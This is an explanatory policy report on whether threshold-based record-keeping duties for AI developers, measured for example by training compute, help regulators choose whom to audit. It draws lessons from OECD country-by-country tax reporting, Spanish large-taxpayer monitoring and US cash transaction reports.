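# Tiered record-keeping duties for AI developers and how well they direct audits

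## Record-keeping tiers and the audits they are meant to guide

Tiered record-keeping duties legally require some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to create and keep more extensive records than others. Legislators sort developers, or the models they build, into tiers by a measured quantity such as computing power or yearly revenue. The value that separates one tier from the next is called a threshold, and developers in the same tier must keep the same documents. A developer above the top threshold may have to write safety plans, report incidents and let outside examiners in, while one below the lowest threshold may have no duties at all. Tax law and the rules on reporting large cash payments have long worked this way, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have similar tiers in their AI laws.

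Tiers are meant both to spare small firms paperwork and to help a regulator decide whom to audit. An audit here is a close examination of a developer's records, practices or models by someone outside the team responsible for them. Few people can carry one out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the organisations specialising in outside safety assessment of the most capable models have only a few hundred full-time staff on that work. METR, a leading non-profit in the field, had between 21 and 50 employees, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the British government's AI Security Institute had a little over 100 technical staff. General-purpose agencies have less of this expertise. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) noted in *Outsider Oversight* that a 2022 US congressional bill on automated decisions proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission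 to close the gap.

AI companies hold most of the information a regulator would need to decide where to send its few auditors. Someone testing a public chatbot cannot see how the developer trained the model, who approved its release, or whether staff are using a stronger, unreleased model. So the regulator has to choose its targets before it knows much about any of them.

### From keeping to auditing

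Documentation duties fall into five tiers, roughly in order of burden. The lightest duty is to keep a record. The EU's data protection law, for instance, requires organisations to assess the risks before they process personal data in high-risk ways, and most of those assessments stay in the organisation's own files. The second duty is to produce the record when an authority asks for it. The third is to file it on a schedule or after an event. The fourth is to publish it, so that rivals, customers and journalists can read it too. The heaviest is to have the record, or the thing it describes, audited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists several laws that require audits, including a New York City rule that automated hiring tools must have an independent bias audit every year and a public summary of the result.

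The order is only rough, since a one-line public notice takes less work than a long file that nobody reads. Audits also differ greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company hands over to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet has the technical means to carry out an audit at the highest level.

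A single law can use most of the steps. The EU's AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Each provider must document certain facts about its model, supply them to authorities or to companies building on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported these duties when enforcement began.

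For choosing whom to audit, the important distinction is whether developers must file records or only produce them on request. A regulator that can only request records must already know whom to ask. Records that are filed or published without a request let it compare developers, and even a missing record can be useful. In late August 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models, sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed training-content summary and had not joined informal talks with the office. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Checking for missing summaries takes little effort and can find firms that neglect their paperwork, but it would not identify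 a developer with a good summary and a dangerous model. The AI Office sent a separate set of requests, about safety and security, to developers that included some of the most advanced.

### A short record in place of a complete file

Tax authorities have long used short records to choose whom to audit. Taxpayers enter totals on their returns and keep the receipts. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) applies a formula to the figures to score how likely an audit is to change the tax bill significantly, and a high score raises the chance of an audit. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), who worked with the IRS on improving this method, describe where the formula comes from in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. Each year the IRS draws about 15,000 returns at random and has examiners check them almost line by line. Its statisticians then compare the returns with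 the examiners' findings to learn which entries tend to go with under-reporting.

A tax return has to point auditors to the files worth opening more reliably than chance would, but it doesn't have to prove anything. The taxpayer must also have kept those files. A law that requires a short filing therefore also needs a longer duty to keep records, because without them an auditor can choose a good target but has nothing to examine.

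AI regulators have no comparable stock of past examinations to fit a formula to. Legislators have instead chosen one or two measures on general grounds, most often training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using compute as an "initial filter". Regulators would use high compute to identify models for closer study, such as testing what a model can do, and the results would determine which precautions the developer must take. Compute is attractive partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. How closely it tracks danger is disputed.

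### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is distinct from hardware speed, which is the number of operations performed per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed.

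A rule of thumb covers dense language models, which use all their parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on every token, or fragment of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

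For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26, so the same model can bring its developer heavy duties in the EU and none in the United States. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports that a model with 405 billion parameters was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what the rule predicts.

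The rule slightly underestimates compute. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reports detailed counts for three older Llama models that were 12 to 20% higher than the rule's estimates. An error of that size would not move a model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP across the EU's threshold, but a model that the rule puts at 0.9 × 10^25 could be on either side. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may use any method it judges accurate to within 30%, and should document its assumptions. One hardware-based method is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. In an example from the European Commission (2025), an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours at half of a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second used about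 10^23 FLOP.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. The rule for estimating training compute still works for these models if it uses active parameters instead of the total, and *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found it close to a fuller count however sparse the model. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, therefore needs only 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below the EU's threshold.

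The other complication is which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a large body of text, because the fine-tuning that followed usually added about 1%. The Commission wants a cumulative total that includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data the developer later discarded. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model from which the new one learned. The choice matters more now that developers devote a lot of computation to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts roughly 10 operations per parameter per token for this process, compared with 6 for pre-training. The total includes a forward pass to write the answers, a second for a reference copy of the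 model to assess them, and ordinary training on them.

### Choosing whom to audit

Raji and colleagues compared how 13 audit schemes, from software quality checks to nursing-home inspections, select their targets. In three, firms voluntarily audit themselves or their suppliers. Third parties conduct the other ten. Five of those cover everyone under the regulator's jurisdiction: makers of children's products, organic producers, companies that publish accounts, large emitters of greenhouse gases in California, and nursing homes. The remaining five select targets by risk, by complaint, by a mixture of the two, or at random.

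Auditing every firm in a tier means regulators don't have to choose which firms to audit, but it requires enough auditors to cover them all. In four of the five universal schemes, the audited firm chooses and pays a private auditor; only nursing homes are inspected by public officials. Who pays the auditor affects the results. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common pool than when the inspected firm paid them. Since a few hundred specialists are available, a universal rule for AI can deliver in-depth audits only while the tier is small.

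A threshold is the crudest kind of risk score, with only two values. A finer score spreads auditors more thinly and, if it is good, more usefully, but the regulator must then decide what to maximise. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found that if the IRS picked audits by revenue gained per dollar spent, almost all of them would fall on people with low incomes, because an audit in the top tenth of the income range can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest. An AI regulator that judged audits by breaches found per auditor-hour would have the same incentive to focus on small developers with simple systems.

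Selecting audits by score also reinforces the score's errors, since the regulator learns nothing about the low-scoring cases it doesn't audit. Henderson and colleagues simulated several ways of selecting audits on nine years of IRS data. Picking only the returns with the highest predicted adjustment recovered plenty of money but gave a badly biased estimate of total under-reporting. Including a small share of random picks greatly reduced the bias, though most random audits fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

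Complaints give regulators information that filings do not contain. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about American nursing homes predicted their next inspection results. They also report that residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods complain less about street conditions, so a regulator guided by complaints alone would serve them worse. For AI models, the harder problem is that outsiders may see nothing to complain about. Those most likely to notice a problem are people who work with model providers and companies that build on someone else's model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox that the AI Office has opened for the first group, which includes engineers and contractors, and a separate channel for the second. A small developer with a dozen loyal employees and no business customers will so generate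 few reports, whatever it does.

### Five tests, tried on fifty invented developers

A threshold can fail to direct audits well in several ways, and five tests distinguish them: coverage, yield, bunching, ageing, and whether an outsider can check who is above the threshold. A simple arithmetic example with invented numbers shows how they interact.

Suppose there are 50 developers. Five are above the threshold, each with a 20% chance of a serious breach, and the other 45 are below it, each with a 2% chance. The expected number of breaches is 5 × 0.20 = 1.0 above the threshold and 45 × 0.02 = 0.9 below it, or 1.9 in all. Suppose also that the regulator can carry out five audits, and that an audit always finds a breach if there is one. Auditing the five developers above the threshold would find 1.0 breaches on average, compared with 0.19 for auditing five chosen at random from all 50.

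Yield is the share of audits that find a serious problem, and the threshold raises it from just under 4% to 20%. But coverage, the share of total risk that lies in the tiers open to close scrutiny, is only 1.0 out of 1.9 breaches, or 53%. The other 0.9 breaches fall in tiers that nobody examines. Brundage and colleagues describe the same tension in terms of two errors, auditing developers needlessly and failing to audit dangerous ones.

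Defenders of high thresholds fairly point out that some breaches are worse than others. If a breach above the line does ten times the harm of one below, the upper tier holds 10 of 10.9 units of harm and coverage rises to 92%. But the regulator has little means of learning the figures for the lower tier. If the true breach rate there is 2%, five random audits will find no breaches about 90% of the time. If it is 10%, they will still find none 59% of the time. The IRS can learn from random audits because it does 15,000 a year, and no AI regulator will have that many developers to audit.

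A short filing from each developer in the lower tier would help more, because it would give the regulator a basis for choosing which of them to audit. Suppose the filings identified five of the 45 developers as having a 10% chance of a breach each, leaving 40 with a 1% chance. The expected number of breaches in the lower tier would still be 0.9. Five extra audits of the identified developers would find 0.5 breaches on average, compared with 0.1 for five audits chosen at random from the lower tier.

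Bunching is an unusual cluster of firms or transactions just below a threshold, a sign that people are adjusting to stay under it. If one of the five risky developers trims its training run to stay below the threshold without becoming any safer, coverage drops to 0.8 out of 1.9, or 42%. The yield from the remaining four is still 20%, so a regulator that tracks only its success rate will not notice the drop. The regulator needs data on developers below the threshold to detect bunching, and with only a few dozen of them, it may struggle to tell a cluster from chance.

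A fixed statutory threshold also becomes a poorer guide for audits as the industry grows and more developers cross it. If 20 of the ordinary developers expand past the threshold with their 2% risk unchanged, the upper tier has 25 members and 1.4 expected breaches, and coverage rises to 74%. But five random audits within that tier would find only 0.28 breaches on average, a yield below 6%, so the regulator would need either more auditors or a second way of choosing whom to audit.

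Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would catch a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year, but developers could not be sure in advance where it would fall. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the 10^25 threshold, which dates from 2023, despite pressure from experts and EU governments.

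The last test is whether anyone other than the developer can establish who is above the threshold. Revenue does fairly well, at least for listed companies, whose accounts already undergo outside audits. Training compute should do well too. Heim and Koessler argue that the companies renting out the chips could confirm how much a customer used without learning any trade secrets. Tax reporting offers some encouragement, since people whose employers and banks report their income to the authorities are much more likely to declare it correctly. But no such arrangement yet exists for AI. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regime has an independent technical way to verify a reported compute figure or confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Misreporting compute reduces coverage just as trimming a training run to stay below the threshold does, but it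 need not leave a cluster of figures just below the threshold, because a developer can make a false figure as low as it likes.

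## Transfer-pricing records: exempting small transactions from full documentation

Companies in the same multinational group sell each other goods, lend each other money and license each other's patents. The prices they charge each other are called transfer prices, and they affect which country gets to tax the profit. Suppose a factory in a country with a 30% tax rate makes a product for €60 and sells it to a sister company in a country with a 5% rate, which resells it for €100. The group earns €40 before tax whatever the transfer price. At a transfer price of €90, the factory earns €30 and the group pays €9.50 in tax. At €65, the factory earns only €5 and the group's tax falls to €3.25.

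When companies in the same group trade with each other, tax law generally requires them to use the price that two unrelated companies would have agreed, known as the arm's-length price. For a component that only one firm makes, or a brand that nobody has sold, there is no such price to look up. Companies therefore defend their prices with a study that describes what each party does, owns and risks, and compares the outcome with similar deals between independent firms. A large group can have thousands of internal transactions, and the tax authorities in both countries involved may ask for a study of each one.

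### How the files became too big to use

The United States introduced the first documentation rules for transfer pricing in 1994. The *White Paper on Transfer Pricing Documentation* (2013), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which governments coordinate much of their tax policy, describes how these rules began and spread. American officials had worried that some companies were reporting aggressive figures and working out a justification only if someone objected. The new rules let companies escape penalties for prices the government later corrected if they had written their analysis before filing the tax return. Other countries followed, each with its own list of documents. One company went from about ten studies a year in the early 1990s to roughly 2,000 by 2007.

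Business representatives told the OECD that transfer-pricing studies had grown so bulky that local auditors often couldn't absorb them and asked questions already answered in them. They also complained that many countries had no materiality threshold, meaning a size below which a transaction needs no full study. Most said companies would probably apply their own threshold anyway, to save money. The OECD had spoken to only a few firms, but some tax officials were also unhappy, describing studies that felt "canned" and were apparently pasted together from earlier ones.

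The studies also gave tax offices little help in choosing which companies to audit. Most countries asked about the local company's side of each deal and very little about the rest of the group. The OECD warned that tax offices could pursue minor matters in great detail and miss larger ones. Some countries had already added short forms to help them choose cases. Australia and Norway, for example, had companies list their foreign related parties, the amounts involved and the pricing method with their annual return. In 2010 Australia also sent multinationals more than 150 questionnaires about particular risks, such as business restructurings.

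### The 2013 proposal

The OECD wanted to separate the information a tax office needs to choose a case from the information it needs to work on one. It proposed two files. A master file would describe the whole group once, for every country: its lines of business, where it held its patents and brands, how it lent money internally, and which tax rulings it had obtained. A local file would contain the detailed analysis of transactions involving the company in one country, and only the material ones. (The OECD called this a two-tier approach, but its tiers were kinds of document, not classes of taxpayer.)

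It left each country to set its own materiality threshold, taking into account the size of its economy, the group's importance there, and the size of both the local company and the whole group. A royalty of €5 million might be trivial in Germany but a noticeable part of the tax base on a small island. The local file would also give total charges for each category of transaction, which makes it harder to hide a large flow of money in many small payments.

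The OECD thought rough figures were enough for choosing which cases to examine. It gave the example of a company based in a high-tax country that reports 85% of its income in low-tax countries but has 80% of its staff and assets in high-tax ones. Those percentages suggest that the company deserves more attention than one whose profits, staff and assets are in the same places, though they don't prove that any price is wrong.

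The OECD also saw a legal risk in cutting the paperwork. In some countries, the documentation rules were the main or only authority under which a tax office could demand information for an audit, so a shorter list of required documents would have weakened audits. The OECD therefore wanted every country to have separate powers to demand further records once it had chosen a case to audit, including records held abroad by another part of the group.

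The Tax Adviser, an American trade magazine, expected the plan to bring relief to small multinationals whose transactions all fell below the materiality thresholds. But International Tax Review's *OECD’s plan to simplify documentation requirements could have the opposite effect* reported a revenue official's warning that companies might face a heavier burden.

### Three documents and one worldwide threshold

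A month before the White Paper appeared, G8 leaders had asked the OECD for a common template showing where multinationals earn their profits and pay their taxes. The final standard therefore included a third document, the country-by-country report. The standard is called Action 13 because it was the thirteenth of 15 measures against profit shifting. In *Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting, Action 13* (2015), the OECD wrote that one purpose of the standard was to help decide "where audit resources can most effectively be deployed".

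| Document | What it holds | Who prepares it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master file | An overview of the group's worldwide business and transfer-pricing policies | Multinational groups, subject to national exemptions | The tax authority of each country that requires it |
| Local file | Detailed analysis of material transactions between the local company and the rest of the group | Multinational groups, subject to national exemptions | The tax authority of the country concerned |
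| Country-by-country report | For each country: revenue, profit before tax, tax paid and accrued, capital, accumulated earnings, number of employees and tangible assets; also a list of the group's companies and their main activities | Groups with at least €750 million in revenue in the previous year | The parent company's tax authority, which passes it to those of the other countries where the group operates |

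The parent has a year after its financial year ends to file the country-by-country report. If its home country doesn't collect or share the report, other countries can demand it from the group's local companies. The OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting* (2015) rules out special exemptions for particular industries, investment funds or unlisted companies, so whether a multinational group must file depends only on its revenue.

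The master file and local file have no common threshold. *Action 13 country by country reporting* (2016), a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes them as duties for all multinationals. The OECD wants each country to set materiality thresholds suited to its own economy, according to the tax news site RegFollower. But governments committed only to the country-by-country report, and the other two documents remained recommendations.

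As a result, the shortest of the three records comes from the fewest groups. A mid-sized multinational may have to prepare two long files in every country where it operates, while the tax offices there receive no brief overview to help them judge whether the files are worth reading.

The OECD estimated that the €750 million threshold would exempt 85 to 90% of multinational groups, while those still reporting would control about 90% of corporate revenues. On those figures, the average reporting group has at least 50 times the revenue of the average exempt one. The OECD made the estimate before any group had filed, and it measured coverage by revenue, which is only a proxy for the profit that groups shift, though probably a decent one.

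### Limits on using the report

A tax office may use a country-by-country report to assess risk, compile statistics and decide what to ask next. It may not treat the report as proof that a group's prices are wrong, or as a substitute for analysing individual transactions. It also may not recalculate a group's taxable income by applying a formula to the figures, such as one that assigns profit to each country in proportion to its staff. If it does, the officials who represent that country in cross-border tax disputes must promptly concede the recalculation.

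The figures in the reports are too coarse to support a tax assessment. The OECD's handbook for tax offices lists warning signs in the reports and explains how each could have an innocent cause. Tax authorities must also keep the reports at least as confidential as information they receive under a tax treaty.

Governments may stop sending country-by-country reports to a country without proper controls on their use, and that country may not demand them from local companies instead, according to the OECD's *Review of Country-by-Country Reporting (BEPS Action 13)* (2020). Dancau (2025), in *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025*, counted 89 jurisdictions with sufficient controls, up from 84 the year before. By then more than 120 had passed laws requiring the reports, according to EY's *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action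 13*.

### Groups on either side of €750 million

Because the duty begins at a fixed revenue, researchers can compare groups that must report with slightly smaller ones that are exempt. Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, made this comparison for the European Union using two methods. A regression discontinuity tested for a jump at the threshold, assuming that groups just above and just below it are otherwise alike. A difference-in-differences comparison tested whether the reporting groups changed more than the exempt ones after the rule took effect. The reporting groups' effective tax rates (tax as a share of pre-tax profit) rose by one to two percentage points. Signs that they were shifting less profit appeared only from 2018, and Joshi called the effect on shifting limited so far.

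Hugger (2019), in *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance*, used difference-in-differences to compare 11,083 groups from 98 countries from 2010 to 2018. About 3,200 had to report, and the rest had at least a quarter of the revenue at which reporting becomes mandatory. Effective tax rates rose by just under one percentage point more among the reporting groups, from an average of 28.6%. The effect disappeared when Hugger repeated the test with a false threshold at twice the real one, which makes it less likely that larger groups' tax rates were already following a different trend.

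The response was strongest where the reports gave tax offices new information. Effective tax rates rose by 1.8 points among groups whose home country collected and shared the report, but by only 0.2 points among groups that reported solely through their foreign subsidiaries. Tax authorities don't exchange reports filed that way. American groups, which already had to give the US authorities details of all their subsidiaries, barely responded. Groups with many patents and other intangible assets, which the report leaves out, also seemed to respond less, although that result was borderline.

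However, the reporting groups did not pay more tax relative to their assets. Since their effective tax rate was higher, this implies that they had less profit to tax. Hugger found that their revenue grew about 2.3 percentage points more slowly than that of exempt groups and that they invested less, but did not fully explain the discrepancy. De Simone and Olbert (2021), in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure*, also found that companies changed their investments. They interpreted this as companies moving real activity in Europe to support their existing tax arrangements, and simplifying their structures to look less aggressive. A later University of Waterloo thesis, *Examinations of the Relations Between Tax-Motivated Income Shifting and Private and Public…*, concluded that research had found no robust evidence of a significant fall in profit shifting.

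Joshi and Hugger measured changes in company accounts, not in audits. Their results suggest that the prospect of being compared across countries deters some tax avoidance. It is still unknown whether tax offices now choose better cases and so get a higher yield.

Hugger also looked for bunching just below the threshold, in a fixed sample of 8,542 groups. Before the rule, an average of 235 groups a year had revenues between 90% and 100% of the threshold. That number was 6% higher in 2016, 11% higher in 2017 and 21% higher in 2018, or about 50 extra groups in 2018. The share of groups just above the threshold also rose by about 8%, so ordinary growth may explain some of the increase. But in a separate test of the 2016–2018 figures, Hugger found a break at the threshold that was unlikely to be chance.

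The fifty groups that escaped reporting were a small part of the sample, but they tended to be ones that a tax office would have wanted to see. Among groups with below-median effective tax rates, the excess below the threshold was about 20%, compared with 4% among the rest. It was also about five times as large for private companies as for listed ones, which already disclose more.

Individual cases are harder to judge. The Taiwanese electronics maker HTC's revenue fell from 233% of the threshold in 2017 to 93% in 2018, after it sold a large part of its business to Google. A tax office looking only at revenue couldn't tell such a sale from a reorganisation meant to avoid reporting.

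### Proposals to move the threshold

Governments had agreed in 2015 to reconsider the threshold by the end of 2020. In the consultation for that review, the OECD noted that some tax authorities had seen groups that appeared to have split into smaller ones, each below €750 million. Others were concerned about wealthy families that own several groups directly, so that no parent company combines their revenues. The OECD suggested counting such groups together if at least two of them exceeded a fraction of the threshold, perhaps a quarter or a third. It acknowledged that an owner could still avoid the rule by splitting a business into smaller pieces.

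Campaigners wanted a much lower threshold. The Financial Transparency Coalition's *Submission letter OECD consultation on CBCR* (2020) proposed using the EU's definition of a large undertaking. A company meets that definition if it exceeds two of three limits: €20 million in assets, €40 million in turnover and 250 employees. According to RegFollower's account of the 79 responses, a group of 33 US senators also favoured a lower threshold, arguing that it would particularly help developing countries.

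The OECD countered that reporting groups already controlled around 90% of corporate revenues, so a lower threshold would add many reports but cover little more revenue, and might overwhelm tax offices still learning to use the existing reports. This argument makes sense for the world as a whole but is less persuasive for a country with no large groups of its own, where a multinational with €300 million in revenue might be one of the biggest taxpayers. A more basic problem was that many developing countries still could not obtain reports filed abroad in 2023, as RegFollower noted.

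The review also raised two technical faults. Countries with other currencies had converted €750 million at the January 2015 exchange rate, and their thresholds had since diverged. The test also depends on a single year's revenue, so a group near the threshold may have to report in some years and not others, which leaves gaps in its record. One option was to require a report from any group above the threshold in at least two of the previous four years. That rule would make bunching harder, because a group would have to hold its revenue down for three years out of four.

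The threshold was still €750 million in September 2025, according to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country by country reporting* (2025). By then tax authorities had more than 4,900 bilateral arrangements for exchanging the reports, roughly double the number in early 2020. A new 15% global minimum tax applies to groups above the same threshold, as RegFollower explained in 2026. This gives companies another reason to stay below it, which will make it harder for researchers to tell how much of any future bunching is due to reporting.

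### Tax at stake and danger at stake

Neither the OECD, in these documents, nor the researchers who studied its threshold compared these rules with AI record-keeping, so any implications for AI developers are inferences from their work.

The comparison between tax and AI is weakest on company size. Revenue roughly limits how much tax a group can avoid, because a company with €50 million in sales can't ordinarily move €100 million of trading profit abroad. Exempting small groups therefore limits the loss even if all of them cheat. Sales don't limit the harm an AI developer can cause in this way. A company with a dozen employees and few customers could release a model that helps people build weapons. Revenue is still evidence of what a developer can afford to build, since the largest training runs are expensive, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the developer's models are.

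Exempting small transactions is a better model for AI law than exempting small companies. Under the OECD's approach, even the largest multinational group can skip the full analysis of a trivial payment between its own companies. An AI law could excuse large developers from full documentation of minor models but require it for high-risk models from developers of any size. Defining "minor" would be difficult because AI models have no equivalent of a transaction's monetary value.

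A size threshold in the tax system also determines only who reports. Tax offices then look for mismatches in the reports, such as large profits in a country with hardly any staff. An AI regulator would need a comparable warning sign, possibly a highly capable model with very little safety testing. Hugger's finding on intangible assets suggests that a short record may affect developers least when it omits what matters most about them.

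Filings meant to guide AI audits would also have to arrive sooner than tax filings do, before a model's release or soon after it. A country-by-country report can arrive a year after the end of the period it covers, and the tax office can still recover unpaid tax with interest. In that time, an AI developer might have released several newer models, and some harms can't be reversed.

AI law could more directly copy the limits on using the reports. A regulator could open an audit based on a filing, but would need evidence from the audit to penalise the developer for an unsafe model. Developers would then have less to fear from reporting an awkward figure accurately. The law would still need a separate penalty for false filings.

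## How firms and depositors behave near a reporting threshold

A multinational group that stays below €750 million in revenue avoids both a reporting duty and the scrutiny the report might bring, so it is hard to tell which it wanted to escape. Spain's €6 million revenue threshold changes only the scrutiny. Firms on either side face the same tax rules and file the same forms, but the tax authority monitors the larger ones more closely.

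### Spain's large-taxpayer unit

The Spanish tax authority set up its Large Taxpayers Unit in 1995 for firms with annual operating revenue above €6 million. Software compares every company's tax return with its published accounts and with what its banks and trading partners report, and an official follows up any discrepancy. The unit has more officials per firm than the rest of the tax authority, and they are better qualified and more experienced.

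In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) studied how Spanish firms responded to a revenue threshold of €6 million. They used 285,570 sets of accounts that companies must file with a public registry, from firms with revenues between €3 million and €9 million in the years 1995 to 2007. To measure bunching, they estimated how many firms would have reported each level of revenue if the threshold hadn't existed. They did this by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers of firms away from €6 million and extending it across the range around the threshold. Compared with this curve, more firms reported revenue just below the threshold and fewer reported revenue between €6 million and about €6.5 million.

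Reported revenue was about €94,000 (1.6%) lower than it would have been, averaged over all firms in the affected range, including those that did not adjust. The journal version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), puts this average at about €121,000. Firms that did adjust cut their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000. About 250 firms a year were bunching, while the unit covered roughly 30,000, so it missed less than 1% of the firms it should have monitored.

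Spain also offered smaller firms a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, but firms did not bunch below the revenue limit for that rate. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez took this as a sign that firms expected closer monitoring to be costly. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lower rate applied only to the first €90,000 to €120,000 of profit and saved a firm at most about €6,000 a year.

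A smaller cluster of firms appeared near €4.75 million in revenue. Spanish firms must hire a private auditor if they exceed two of three limits for two years running: €4.75 million in revenue, €2.4 million in assets, and 50 employees. The audit costs a firm of that size €10,000 to €30,000 a year. Since a firm can also avoid the audit by holding down its assets or staff, a count of firms by revenue would show only part of the avoidance.

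### Hidden sales or real cuts

A firm can stay below €6 million by selling less or concealing some of its sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez could not observe concealed sales, so they looked at what firms spent on materials and wages as a share of reported revenue.

Suppose a firm sells €6.3 million of goods and spends €4.9 million on materials and €660,000 on wages, or 78% and 10.5% of its revenue. If it hides €400,000 of sales but reports its costs truthfully, those shares rise to 83% and 11.2%. If many firms did this, the average shares would be higher just below the threshold than just above it. If firms instead cut output to stay below the threshold, both averages would be lower just below it than just above it, because these firms would be more productive than others of the same size and need less material and labour for each euro of sales.

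The two averages moved in opposite directions. Materials fell from almost 80% of revenue below the threshold to 78% above it, while wages rose from 10% to 11%. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez concluded that bunching firms were hiding sales and misreporting costs. Claiming extra materials reduces both value-added tax and profit tax, and paying some wages off the books avoids payroll tax. The test rules out real cuts as the whole explanation, but it relies on averages and cannot show what any particular firm did. Sectors with larger workforces bunched about as much as the others, which does not fit the idea that firms with many employees bunch less because someone might report them.

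Reported taxable profit also rose at the threshold, from 5% of revenue to 6%. The gap persisted among firms well below or well above €6 million, so a few hundred bunching firms could not have caused it. Closer monitoring seems to have made the larger firms report more of their profit.

### Why a paper trail matters

The response was about twice as strong in some sectors as in others. It averaged €110,000 to €150,000 among metal manufacturers, transport firms and specialised builders, which make less than 10% of their sales to final consumers. The average was €60,000 to €70,000 among retailers, restaurants and hotels, which make more than 80% of their sales to final consumers.

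A business customer wants a record of what it buys, because it can deduct the cost. Since the 1980s Spanish firms have also had to declare how much they trade with their suppliers and clients. If a metalworks hides a €50,000 sale, any official with time to check will probably find it on the customer's form. A diner who pays cash and throws away the receipt leaves no record to compare with the restaurant's. The metalworks therefore has more to fear from extra auditors than the restaurant does, and more reason to stay below the threshold. Restaurants may well evade more tax than manufacturers, but in ways that even good auditors struggle to find.

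Extra auditors are therefore most useful where someone else has already recorded the transaction. The unit's 125 highly qualified auditors cost only €250 to €333 a year for each firm they monitored. The monitoring led firms just above the threshold to report about €60,000 more taxable profit each, worth €19,500 in corporate tax. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez recommended extending the unit to smaller firms. Their cost estimate leaves out the time firms spend answering questions, but that time would have to be very expensive to outweigh the extra tax.

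Small firms can be responsible for much of the tax that goes unpaid. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) cite an estimate that small firms account for 43% of the gap between tax owed and tax collected in the United Kingdom, yet tax authorities tend to concentrate their audits on large firms.

### Twenty-one million cash reports a year

American banks must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The duty also covers casinos and money services businesses, such as shops that transfer money abroad. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 20.9 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, up from 12.9 million in 2002. The Treasury chose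 the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports.

Investigators open few of the reports filed. Of the 167 million reports filed over ten years, law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's online portal. In 2023 they opened fewer than 3% of the ten years' reports, even counting those opened in several agencies' internal systems. These figures may be too high or too low. Some systems log a report as opened when an official has only loaded a page that includes it, while the portal shows some of a report's contents in its search results without logging anything.

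The reports are useful even though few are opened, because investigators mainly search them for people they already suspect. GAO estimated from a survey that 96% of the agencies with direct access had used the reports within the previous three years or so. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reported that 66.8% of investigations by the IRS's criminal division had a main subject linked to a cash report. The reports are far less useful for deciding whom to investigate. According to GAO, only about 35 of the division's cases a year began with one.

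The size of a transaction is also a poor guide to whether investigators will want the report. In 2023 they opened 3.4% of the reports on sums above $50,000 and 2.2% of those on smaller sums. The type of business made more difference. They opened nearly 10% of recent reports from money services businesses, compared with 2.7% of those from banks and similar institutions. Over the full ten years, they opened 1.5% of reports involving petrol stations. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have cut filings by 65%, but it would have removed reports on smaller sums from money services businesses along with those about petrol stations.

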